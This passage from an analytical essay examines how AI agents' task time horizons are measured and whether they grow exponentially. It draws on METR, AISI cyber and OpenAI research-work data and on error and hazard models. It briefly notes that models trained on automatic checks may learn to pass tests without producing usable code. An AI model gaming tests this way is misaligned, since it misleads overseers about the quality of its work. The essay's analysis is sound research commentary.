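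Even so, success rates on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks improved at similar speeds. Up to March 2025, messiness seemed to lower the horizon without changing its doubling time. But the comparison ended before most of the growth that might be superexponential. It also covered only moderately messy tasks, so it provides little evidence about how fast models improve at work that would score 12 for messiness.

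METR later examined the scoring. In 2025 it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks. When METR's reviewers assessed the code as a whole, including its documentation, readability and the model's own tests, they found none of it ready to use as is. Another METR study found that, for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests.

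Stricter scoring of this kind would lower every horizon drastically but need not change the growth rate. Suppose maintainers reject half of all passing solutions, whatever the length of the task. The success rate then stays below 50%, so the model has no 50% horizon. Its 25% horizon, however, equals the 50% horizon that METR reports, so it doubles just as fast.

The growth rate changes only if the rejected share changes, either over time or with task length. More training on automatic checks could raise that share if models learn to pass tests without improving the rest of their code. METR's chart would then overstate the growth in useful work. The share could also fall as models learn to write cleaner code, in which case useful work would be growing faster than the chart shows.

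### TH2 and the judgement tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues addressed both the shortage of long tasks and the dependence on checkable answers. TH2 adds longer tasks, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week is longer than any task in TH1.1, so the newest horizons depend heavily on the added tasks.

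Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. METR timed people on most of the shorter tasks, so errors in the estimates could change the apparent shape of growth. If experts overestimated the length of the new tasks by 50% and the times for the shorter ones are right, the newest horizons would be 0.58 doublings too long. A measured doubling time of 110 days over the past year would then correspond to a true doubling time of about 134 days. Estimates that are too low would hide growth by a similar amount.

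Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the evaluations by whether METR could use them in its work. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models have nevertheless improved at designing evaluations. A year earlier, METR rated the models' designs "clearly below the bar". Recent models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", although Faisal says a promising design is still not usable. A time horizon based on checkable tasks would not reflect this progress. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the limits of AI benchmarks, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall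 short on open-ended tasks.

There are too few judgement tasks to tell whether growth on them is exponential. METR's ratings place a model above or below a threshold and do not convert into human working time, so they cannot be used to calculate a doubling time. Two ratings a year apart can show improvement, but detecting an acceleration would take at least three ratings on a scale with equal steps. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects their trends to remain difficult to establish.

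## Does the same growth appear in other fields and in real work?

METR's suites consist mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons in other work could be far shorter and still follow the same curve. If METR's horizon is H and the horizon in some other kind of work is H/G, then G is the gap between them. With a constant gap, both trends bend on the same dates, and the other work just reaches each task length later. If the gap itself doubles at a steady rate, the other horizon grows more slowly:

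1/D(work) = 1/D(METR) − 1/D(gap)

where each D is a doubling time. If METR's horizon doubles every 4 months and the gap every 12, the horizon in the other work doubles every 6 months. That is slower but still exponential. To hide an acceleration completely, the gap would have to widen faster and faster.

### Nine other benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from published results on nine existing benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had 50% horizons from 50 to somewhat over 200 minutes, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this group, with a doubling time of about four months since 2024.

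Agents' horizons for operating ordinary computer programs and websites were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling, which fits METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. The tasks on OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, are short even for people. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, people complete about 73% of them, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%.

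Part of this gap may come from inaccurate mouse clicks, which the OSWorld paper found in more than 75% of a sample of failures. If developers fixed this one skill, the horizon could jump without any wider change in the pace of AI progress. But agents did about as badly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying code, so clicking may not explain the whole gap.

Self-driving improved far more slowly. METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement (the human taking over) as success at a one-hour task. If disengagements are equally likely at every moment and happen every k minutes on average, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This chance falls to one half at t = k × ln 2, so the 50% horizon is about 69% of the average time between disengagements. By this measure, the horizon of Tesla's software doubled about every 20 months. METR thinks Waymo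 is probably far ahead of Tesla, so this doubling time may not describe the best self-driving systems.

These different rates matter for work that needs several skills at once. Suppose a job needs one skill with a 1-minute horizon that doubles every 4 months and another with a 30-minute horizon that doubles every 20 months. The first skill limits the job for about two years, until both horizons reach roughly 70 minutes. The second then limits it, so the job's horizon doubles every 20 months instead of every 4, even though neither skill's growth rate has changed. METR likewise expects the date and speed of automation to depend on how fast AI improves at the last skills it acquires.

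All these doubling times are rough. For some benchmarks, METR had only each model's overall score. It assumed that the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 with each doubling of task length, as they do on average in its own suite, and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. Some of the task lengths are also guesses. Thomas Kwa assigned 8, 20 and 40 minutes to easy, medium and hard programming problems, based on how long they took him when he was preparing for job interviews. If the hard problems take 80 minutes, they are 3.3 doublings longer than the easy ones instead of 2.3, and a four-month doubling time becomes 2.8 months.

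METR found that growth in every field was consistent with an exponential or slightly superexponential trend, and that it was slowing in none. But METR calculated only one average doubling time per benchmark, and most benchmarks cover too narrow a range of task lengths to show a gradual change. Kwa estimates that the programming problems take from 4 to 80 minutes. That range covers 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months at four months each. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, a test on METR's chart would still fail to detect the change after 18 months about six times in seven.

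The agreement between fields is also weaker evidence than agreement between nine independent benchmarks would be. Many of the results come from the same few families of models, so one improvement in training can speed up several trends at once. METR adds that benchmarks in general, including its own, favour checkable work, and that people may tend to build them in fields where they expect progress soon.

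### The cyber horizon

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) maintains a separate series of time horizons for cybersecurity, based on tasks in which models must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on the 80% horizon and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text models read and write) per task. With this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

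In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for models since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

The drop in the estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 is too abrupt for a gradual change of pace. If both estimates started in November 2024, the horizon doubled 1.5 times in the first 12 months and 3.2 times in the first 15, so more than half of the doublings came in the last three months. That is possible, but the older estimate may have started earlier or used different models. AISI notes that its earlier estimates relied on even fewer models. The newer estimate is more robust, since leaving out any single model only moves it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

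The Mythos and GPT-5.5 results are the strongest sign that growth in the cyber series has accelerated further, but the suite's tasks are too short to show by how much. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. If Mythos's 80% horizon were eight hours, it would be 30 times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, or nearly five doublings in a little over six months.

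A perfect score on six tasks is compatible with a wide range of horizons, though. A model that could do 80% of all cyber tasks of this length would complete six randomly chosen ones without a failure about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). The score therefore fits an 80% horizon of about ten hours, but also one of several weeks. AISI considers it unclear whether the two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

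METR's software tasks don't show the same break. AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizons have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024 without Mythos, and every 4 months with it. METR's suite could still measure Mythos at this threshold, so at least part of the jump in the cyber series was probably specific to cyber tasks.

The token limit probably makes cyber progress look slower than it is, because recent models benefit most from a larger budget. Without the limit, though, success rates would be too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The result also depends on which version of a model AISI tests. A later version of Mythos was the first to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must attack in many steps. Measured ability can therefore jump without the release of a new model.

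### OpenAI's records of research work

Since September 2026, OpenAI has published how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. Nobody designed these tasks as a test. In the company's November report, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI describes these as tasks that agents complete on their own.

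OpenAI's September report says that an AI agent classified tasks as successes or failures where it could establish what had happened, and that the human times were also estimates. OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes and any chart point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, OpenAI updated the method for its November report, so the two reports don't form a single series.

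Leaving out uncertain outcomes brings back some of benchmarks' bias towards work that is easy to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a direct test of work that is harder to check. The researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Among other failings, the agents dropped promising ideas after trying them on poor or synthetic data and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

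The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The test also measures performance at only one date, so it doesn't show a growth rate. The same is true so far of the judgement tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

What counts as success also depends heavily on human help. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. In the same report, it announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is about work done under human direction, so it doesn't mean that agents had a 50% horizon of several days.

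Success rates vary widely by kind of work. The rates below come from the November report, some as reported in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, and the other rows are narrower tasks.

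| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run models | 25% |

With differences this large, the average success rate can rise just because researchers delegate more of the work that agents are good at. Suppose there are two kinds of task, with fixed success rates of 70% and 15%. If the easier kind grows from 15% to 56% of all tasks, the average rises from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Such a large shift within seven months seems unlikely, but an increase of only ten percentage points in the easier kind's share would still add 5.5 points to the average, about a quarter of the rise that OpenAI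 reported for tasks of two to four hours.

Changes in the mix of work could bias the measured improvement up or down. OpenAI reported that researchers' use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs had grown notably by August, and these kinds of work have the highest success rates in the table. Researchers were also delegating higher-level tasks, which would lower the average success rate if those tasks are harder for their length. OpenAI warns that the changing mix may account for some of the improvement. To separate this effect from real improvement, it would have to publish monthly success rates for each kind of work at a fixed task length.

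### The gap between benchmarks and real work

Naam uses these records to argue that METR's chart badly misrepresents what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80% horizon in real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and errors in the agents' tools. He extrapolates the corresponding benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The benchmark horizons are 41 times as long as the real-work horizon at Google and 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI.

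These ratios imply benchmark horizons of about 6 and 9 hours, which METR hasn't measured for the models in question. The longest METR-measured 80% horizon in Naam's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 27 times Google's figure and 15 times OpenAI's, so the gap is large even without the extrapolation.

Much of Naam's 33-fold gap has a known cause. METR's human times come from people who are new to the task and can take several times as long as experienced staff. If OpenAI's estimates assume one of its own researchers, they would be much shorter than METR's for the same task. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of 3.3, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

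If the gap stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag by five doublings, or about 20 months if each doubling takes four months. Naam's claim that the gap is widening matters more for the shape of growth. He writes that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a rough check. It uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, which are their geometric midpoints and are one doubling apart. In March the odds of success were 0.30 and 0.15, so doubling the length halved the odds. Extended to shorter tasks, that curve gives a 50% success rate at 51 minutes and 80% at 13 minutes. In October the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, which gives 50% at 133 minutes and 80% at 16 minutes.

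| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's, but the 80% horizon hardly grew. At the 110-day doubling time that METR reportedly found in November, a benchmark horizon would have doubled 1.9 times over these seven months. The gap would have widened by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% threshold and about 3 at the 80% threshold. Naam's claim of a rapidly widening gap therefore depends on using the 80% threshold.

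The 80% figures are also much less reliable, because neither group of tasks had a success rate close to 80%. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time about six months. The 50% horizon would have risen only from 133 to 141 minutes. A rate from 50 independent sessions, the minimum for a point on OpenAI's September chart, has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The October result of 16 minutes matches Naam's figure but doesn't confirm it, because only his includes the upward adjustment.

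Requests that no agent could fulfil also distort horizons measured at high success thresholds. Suppose that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, and that 10% of requests are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all requests, an agent must then succeed at 89% of the possible ones. That requires odds of eight to one instead of four to one, so the measured 80% horizon is half as long. If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent needs odds of 16 to one and the horizon halves again. If 20% are impossible, there is no 80% horizon. The 50% horizon falls by only about an eighth as the share of impossible requests rises from 10% to 15%.

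So a small change in what researchers ask for could cancel a doubling of the 80% horizon. If they gave agents vaguer requests as the models improved, the measured horizon could stall while the agents got better at every clearly specified task. Naam adjusts for such requests and writes that his overall conclusions barely change. Any such adjustment requires an estimate of how many requests were unworkable, and settling the growth rate would require an estimate for each month. But real work includes vague requests and broken tools, so for someone deciding how much to hand over to an agent, a horizon that includes those failures is more useful than one that excludes them.

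Google's figure can't show whether the gap is widening, because the company published its chart for only one period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam also criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data, so OpenAI is the only company whose real-work horizon anyone can follow over time.

Others had partly anticipated Naam's argument. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* points out that horizons can vary by many orders of magnitude between tasks, so it isn't surprising if AI has yet to automate real tasks much shorter than an hour. This explains why horizons on real tasks are short, but not why they would fall further behind those on benchmarks. In July 2025, METR wrote that it didn't know whether real tasks differ from benchmarks by a constant factor or in their rate of improvement. In OpenAI's figures for 50% success, the two rates are close enough that the changing mix of tasks could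 account for the whole difference between them.

None of this real-work data can yet distinguish exponential from superexponential growth. Two success rates seven months apart give an average growth rate but don't show whether the rate changed in between. The comparison from June to October covers only four months, and if the first doubling takes four months, both kinds of growth produce exactly one doubling in that time.

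## Are there reasons to expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially?

The measurements don't settle whether growth is exponential or superexponential, so forecasters also rely on arguments about how AI agents improve. In March 2025, just after METR published its chart, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made the best-known argument for superexponential growth.

### The infinite-horizon argument

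Kokotajlo imagines an AI that almost always completes ten-year tasks but can't do 160-year tasks. On an exponential trend, it would need four more doublings to reach 160 years, which might take another two years. He finds this implausible, because an AI that can carry out a ten-year project should already have nearly everything it needs for a 160-year one. He argues that AI will at some point jump to tasks of any length, so the doublings must get quicker before then. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of METR's original paper, likewise notes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at essentially all intellectual work, could technically have an infinite horizon.

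Kokotajlo also suggests a mechanism. If an agent can do tasks up to some length but no longer, it must lack a skill that matters only for the longer ones. People have a finite number of skills that AIs lack, and most of these already matter for fairly short tasks. Going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks takes few new skills, whereas going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks takes many. An AI that learned missing skills at a constant rate would therefore get through the later doublings faster.

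Suppose AIs learn 10 skills a month, and moving from one-hour to two-hour tasks requires 40 new skills. That doubling takes four months. If each later doubling requires 10% fewer new skills than the one before, the next two require 36 and 32.4, and the total across all doublings approaches 400. AIs would learn these 400 skills in 40 months, after which no task would be too long for them. This is the fixed-fraction rule with r = 0.9, the rate Kokotajlo proposed.

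The argument about 160-year tasks, however, concerns tasks far longer than METR can measure, and it doesn't imply a bend in the trend today. Suppose each doubling requires 40 new skills until tasks reach three working years (about 6,000 hours), and longer tasks require no new skills. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, growth would be exponential for 8.6 doublings, or almost three years at four months each. Then the horizon would immediately become infinite. One reader of *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* expects something like this, with exponential growth until the last few doublings. We should expect a bend now only if we believe that the number of new skills per doubling already shrinks for tasks that take hours or days.

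The argument also depends on AIs continuing to learn skills at the same rate. Skills for longer tasks may take longer to learn, because there are fewer examples of long projects to train on and each practice attempt takes more time and compute. If each doubling required 10% fewer skills than the last but each skill took 11% longer to learn, the doubling time would stay about the same.

Whether the horizon must become infinite depends on how we define it. Kokotajlo accepts that if the horizon is the length of task an AI can do, it could keep growing smoothly forever. It must become infinite only if we define it relative to people, as the task length up to which an AI performs as well as they do.

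This difference matters for very long tasks because METR's human times come only from successful attempts. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, after many skilled mathematicians had failed. Under METR's method, the proof would count as a seven-year task, but people can't reliably do such tasks in seven years, or even in a lifetime. An AI that succeeded at half of them would be far better than almost any mathematician, but its horizon would still be finite.

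An infinite value can also come from the unit of measurement. If we rated the best chess program each year by how long a grandmaster would have to think about each move to beat it, the rating would have risen steadily for decades and become infinite soon after Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, without any jump in how well the programs played.

The argument also gives little information about when AGI will arrive. A forecaster who expects AGI and thinks it needs an infinite horizon must conclude that growth will speed up at some point, but that is no reason to expect AGI sooner. A forecaster who used to think a long finite horizon would be enough, and is now persuaded that AGI needs an infinite one, should expect AGI later than before. One of the METR paper's authors explained that they left out a superexponential forecast because it would have depended on a guess, such as whether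 each doubling is 10% or 20% faster than the last. Guessing 20% instead of 10% would halve the time until the horizon becomes infinite.

### Comparing AI with people at every length

The infinite-horizon argument works better for the human-relative horizon, the task length at which an AI's success curve crosses that of METR's human participants, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. In METR's fitted curve, the participants' success rate falls to 50% at 98 minutes and to 22% at 16 hours. An AI can therefore beat them at long tasks even if it rarely succeeds, as long as it fails less often than they do.

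Let the log-odds of success be α − β log₂ t for the AI and a − b log₂ t for people. The two are equal when

log₂ t = (α − a)/(β − b)

GPT-5's curve starts higher than the human curve but falls more steeply, and the two cross at about 4.5 hours. If a later AI's slope β comes closer to the human slope b, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the crossing point goes to infinity, even though α and β change smoothly. METR's 50% horizon lies at log₂ t = α/β, so with a finite α it becomes infinite only if β falls to zero, meaning the AI's success rate no longer falls with task length. An AI could therefore outperform METR's participants at every task length while its METR horizon was still a few hours.

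The crossing point's doubling time of 1.9 months comes from an exponential fit, but *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that a hyperbola fits better. The post compares the two curves for models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max using Akaike weights, which split a total of 1 among competing curves according to how well each fits, with a penalty for extra parameters. For the crossing point, the hyperbola gets a weight of 0.99 and the exponential 0.01. For METR's 50% horizon, the weights are nearly even, at 0.45 and 0.55. The comparison leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the weights are sensitive to such choices, according to the post. The fitted hyperbola reaches infinity in September 2026.

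The point where Claude Opus 4.5's fitted success curve crosses the human curve came close to infinity in November 2025, rising from 440 minutes to 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The model's slope was 0.40, compared with 0.38 for people and 0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both curves put the chance of success on tasks of that length at practically zero, so the figure only means that Claude Opus 4.5 beat METR's participants at every length anyone could test.

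The participants' success rates are a low standard, and METR gives them little weight because participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If people had succeeded at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Claude Opus 4.5's crossing point would be 36 minutes, slightly lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39. The fitted hyperbola would then reach infinity in December 2026, or in April 2027 if the human success rate were 80%. The predicted dates barely move, but the current value falls from hundreds of thousands of years to about half an hour.

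The crossing point may also have fallen again since then. Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours. If its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, its slope is about 0.69, and its curve crosses METR's human curve at roughly 250 hours. Its human-relative horizon would then be far shorter than that of Claude Opus 4.5, a much weaker model. The true 50% horizon could be longer than 16 hours, which would make the slope flatter and raise the crossing point. Because small changes in slope can move the crossing point this much, it is a poor guide to whether growth is hyperbolic.

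### Compounding errors

A simple model of why agents fail at long tasks leads to exponential growth. Suppose a task consists of n steps, each step fails with probability e, and any failure ruins the whole task. If failures are independent, the chance of success is (1 − e)^n. Setting this equal to a threshold q and solving for n gives

n = ln q / ln(1 − e) ≈ −ln q / e

when e is small. For a 50% threshold, the horizon is about 0.69/e steps. An agent that fails at 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that fails at 0.5% has a horizon of 138. If longer human times mean proportionally more steps, halving the error rate doubles the time horizon.

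*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) connects this to computing power, or compute. A model's error rate typically falls as a power of the compute used to train it, and companies have increased that compute exponentially. The error rate therefore falls exponentially over time, and the horizon, which is inversely proportional to the error rate, grows exponentially.

The same improvement looks like a slowdown on tasks of a fixed length. If an agent's per-step error rate kept halving, its success rate on 69-step tasks would rise from 50% to 71%, 84% and then 92%. The gains would shrink even though its horizon doubled with each halving. Flattening benchmark scores are therefore consistent with steady exponential growth in the horizon.

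In this model, the horizon grows superexponentially if the error rate halves at ever shorter intervals. This happens, for example, when the error rate falls by equal amounts instead of equal proportions. If it goes from 4% to 3%, 2%, 1% and finally zero, the horizon goes from 17 steps to 23, 35, 69 and infinity, following the ordinary hyperbola with k = 1. Error rates that fall as a power of compute don't follow this pattern, because they approach zero without reaching it.

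Agents could also learn to recover from errors. If an agent notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes, only e(1 − c) of its steps leave an uncorrected mistake, and the 50% horizon becomes 0.69/(e(1 − c)). Raising c from 50% to 75%, or from 90% to 95%, doubles the horizon.

But better recovery doesn't necessarily make growth superexponential. Suppose the error rate halves every 4 months and the share of errors left unrepaired halves every 12. The horizon then grows by 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 of a doubling per month, so it doubles every 3 months instead of every 4, which is faster but still exponential. The growth rate rises when recovery starts to improve, which would look like a step change, but it keeps rising only if recovery improves at an increasing rate.

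Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found signs that o1 recovers from mistakes better than the November 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks because it completed more of the easy ones. o1 most often failed because it gave up too early, which happened in 16 of its 32 failures.

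### Do agents have a half-life?

We can test the compounding-error model by looking at how success falls with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaces the separate steps with a constant risk of failure, or hazard, for every minute that a person would need. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then succeeds at a task of length t with probability

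P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon is thus a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. If the hazard halves every seven months, the horizon at every success threshold doubles every seven months.

The model also implies that the 80% horizon is always 0.322 (ln 0.8/ln 0.5) times the 50% horizon. Ord considered this close enough to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25, given the noise in the data. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. Its 50% horizon on TH1 was 4 hours 49 minutes, so the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

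Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 also have 80% horizons shorter than the half-life model predicts. A mismatch for one AI model would be weak evidence because its estimates are noisy, but together these results are strong evidence against a single half-life for all tasks.

They don't rule out a constant hazard on each task, with some tasks riskier per minute than others. If 40% of tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes for some agent and the other 60% have a half-life of 18 hours, the agent's average success rate across all tasks is 80% at 28 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 46 minutes, which almost exactly matches Claude Opus 4.5's results. The risky tasks cause nearly all the failures at short lengths, and the agent completes hardly any of them at long lengths. Ord anticipated this possibility in a footnote, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) generalizes it, showing that a mixture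 of constant hazards can reproduce METR's logistic curve exactly whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less.

Ord himself has since given up the constant hazard. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve:

P(success) = exp(−λt^k)

Here λ sets the overall level of risk and k determines how the risk changes during a task. The risk is constant if k = 1 and falls as the agent gets further if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value because its 80% horizon was unusually low. He is puzzled that the estimate was similar to those for other AIs.

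Zhao objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show whether the hazard falls during a task, because mixed difficulty produces the same curve as a falling hazard. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish the two. If the hazard is constant on each task, succeeding on both of two attempts at the same task of length t is as likely as succeeding on one attempt at a task of length 2t. If the hazard falls during a task, a single attempt has that same chance of success at a task longer than 2t, and if the hazard rises, at a shorter one.

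Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's data. Comparisons between attempts from separate batches indicated a rising hazard, as if errors built up, for all five leading models in the TH1 data and three of five in the TH1.1 data. The result disappeared for every leading model when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, which nobody has checked.

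This dispute matters a lot for estimates of 99% horizons but little for the shape of growth. Halving λ multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/k), which is about 3.2 if k is 0.6, 2 if k is 1, and 1.4 if k is 2. In each case, horizons grow exponentially if λ falls exponentially and k stays constant. If k fell from one generation of models to the next, growth could be faster than exponential, because each halving of λ would then lengthen the horizon by a larger factor. According to Ord's account of Hamilton's estimates, k has changed little over the years, and almost all the improvement has come from λ.

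### Reasons to expect slower growth

The skills argument can also point towards a slowdown, if long tasks need abilities that short ones don't. Someone running a months-long project has to keep track of which parts are really finished, notice early that an approach is failing, and remember why they made a decision weeks ago. A task that takes 160 years of human labour would in practice be a year's work for an organisation of 160 people, which also needs planning and management. If earlier doublings each took 40 new skills but the doubling from one-week to two-week tasks takes 60, and AIs still learn 10 a month, the doubling time rises from four months to six.

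Current agents are weak in some of these abilities. Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information, both of which are common in long projects. Memory could be another obstacle. In the standard design of language models, every piece of text interacts with all the text before it, so processing ten times as much text at once can take up to a hundred times as much computation for these interactions. But people don't need a hundred times as much brainpower for a ten-year project as for a one-year project, so a better design could presumably avoid the problem.

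Compute is the other main reason to expect a slowdown. Horizons have grown while companies rapidly increased their spending on it, and they may not be able to keep that up. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen. They treat the horizon as a function of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A 1% rise in this product lengthens the horizon by γ%, so

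growth of horizon = γ × (growth of compute + growth of efficiency)

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also take compute. In the standard economic model of research that they use, the growth of efficiency soon settles at a fixed multiple m of the growth of compute. Substituting this gives

growth of horizon = γ(1 + m) × growth of compute

If γ and m are constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would double the horizon's doubling time.

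To test whether γ is roughly constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. A single value of γ explained 91% of the variation in the models' log horizons within each combination of model family and benchmark. This supports the model only weakly, because they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Developers may have caused the levelling off by not increasing the training data along with model size.

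They then applied the formula to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, a one-month 50% horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month 80% horizon seven years later than on the simple trend. Longer horizons and higher thresholds are delayed more because more of the growth they require happens after the slowdown begins.

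Growth has sped up since then, so the first of these dates now looks too late. At 110 days per doubling, the one-month horizon arrives in the spring of 2027, well before the projected slowdown. A slowdown in 2028 would mainly delay horizons of many months or years, where the infinite-horizon argument predicts the fastest doublings.

The speed-up in 2024 also weakens the case for the model itself, which treats horizon growth from 2019 to 2025 as constant. Unless compute growth sped up by the same factor at the same time, horizon growth is not simply proportional to compute growth. Scaling laws for text prediction give a similar reason for doubt. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under one widely used law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. Whitfill and colleagues find that OpenAI's compute grew about as fast as its models' horizons, or roughly 3.3-fold a year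 if horizons double every seven months, and estimate that better algorithms added a factor of 3.5 a year. At those combined rates, a 90-fold increase in effective compute takes about 22 months, three times as long as horizons took to double. Agents' errors must therefore have fallen for other reasons too, such as training aimed directly at long tasks, and that kind of progress would not necessarily slow as much as compute growth does.

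Whitfill and colleagues also assume that only compute limits research on algorithms, so the supply of researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. This assumption rules out any acceleration from research feedback. They acknowledge that their forecast holds only until AI systems can speed up algorithmic progress without a matching increase in compute.

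## What caused the faster pace, and is AI now speeding up its own development?

Forecasts for the next few years depend on why horizons began to double faster in 2024. If companies found a better way to train models, growth should have sped up while they adopted it, then held steady or slowed once they had most of the benefit. If AI systems are doing a growing share of the research, each generation should help produce the next one sooner, and the doubling time should keep shrinking.

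Both explanations can fit the same two years of data. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in late November 2025 and a doubling time of three and a half months. In the "slowing" column, growth slows evenly during 2026 until the doubling time is back at seven months, where it stays. In the "feedback" column, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Horizons are in hours.

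| Date | Slowing | Steady | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2026 | 26 | 34 | 41 |
| End of 2026 | 40 | 73 | 121 |
| End of 2027 | 130 | 790 | 23,000 |

In September 2026 the highest value is 1.6 times the lowest, which is within the usual error of a single estimate. By the end of 2027 it is more than 170 times the lowest. Finding the cause before then requires looking beyond the horizon chart, at how companies train their models and what happens inside their research teams.

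### Reinforcement learning as a one-off gain

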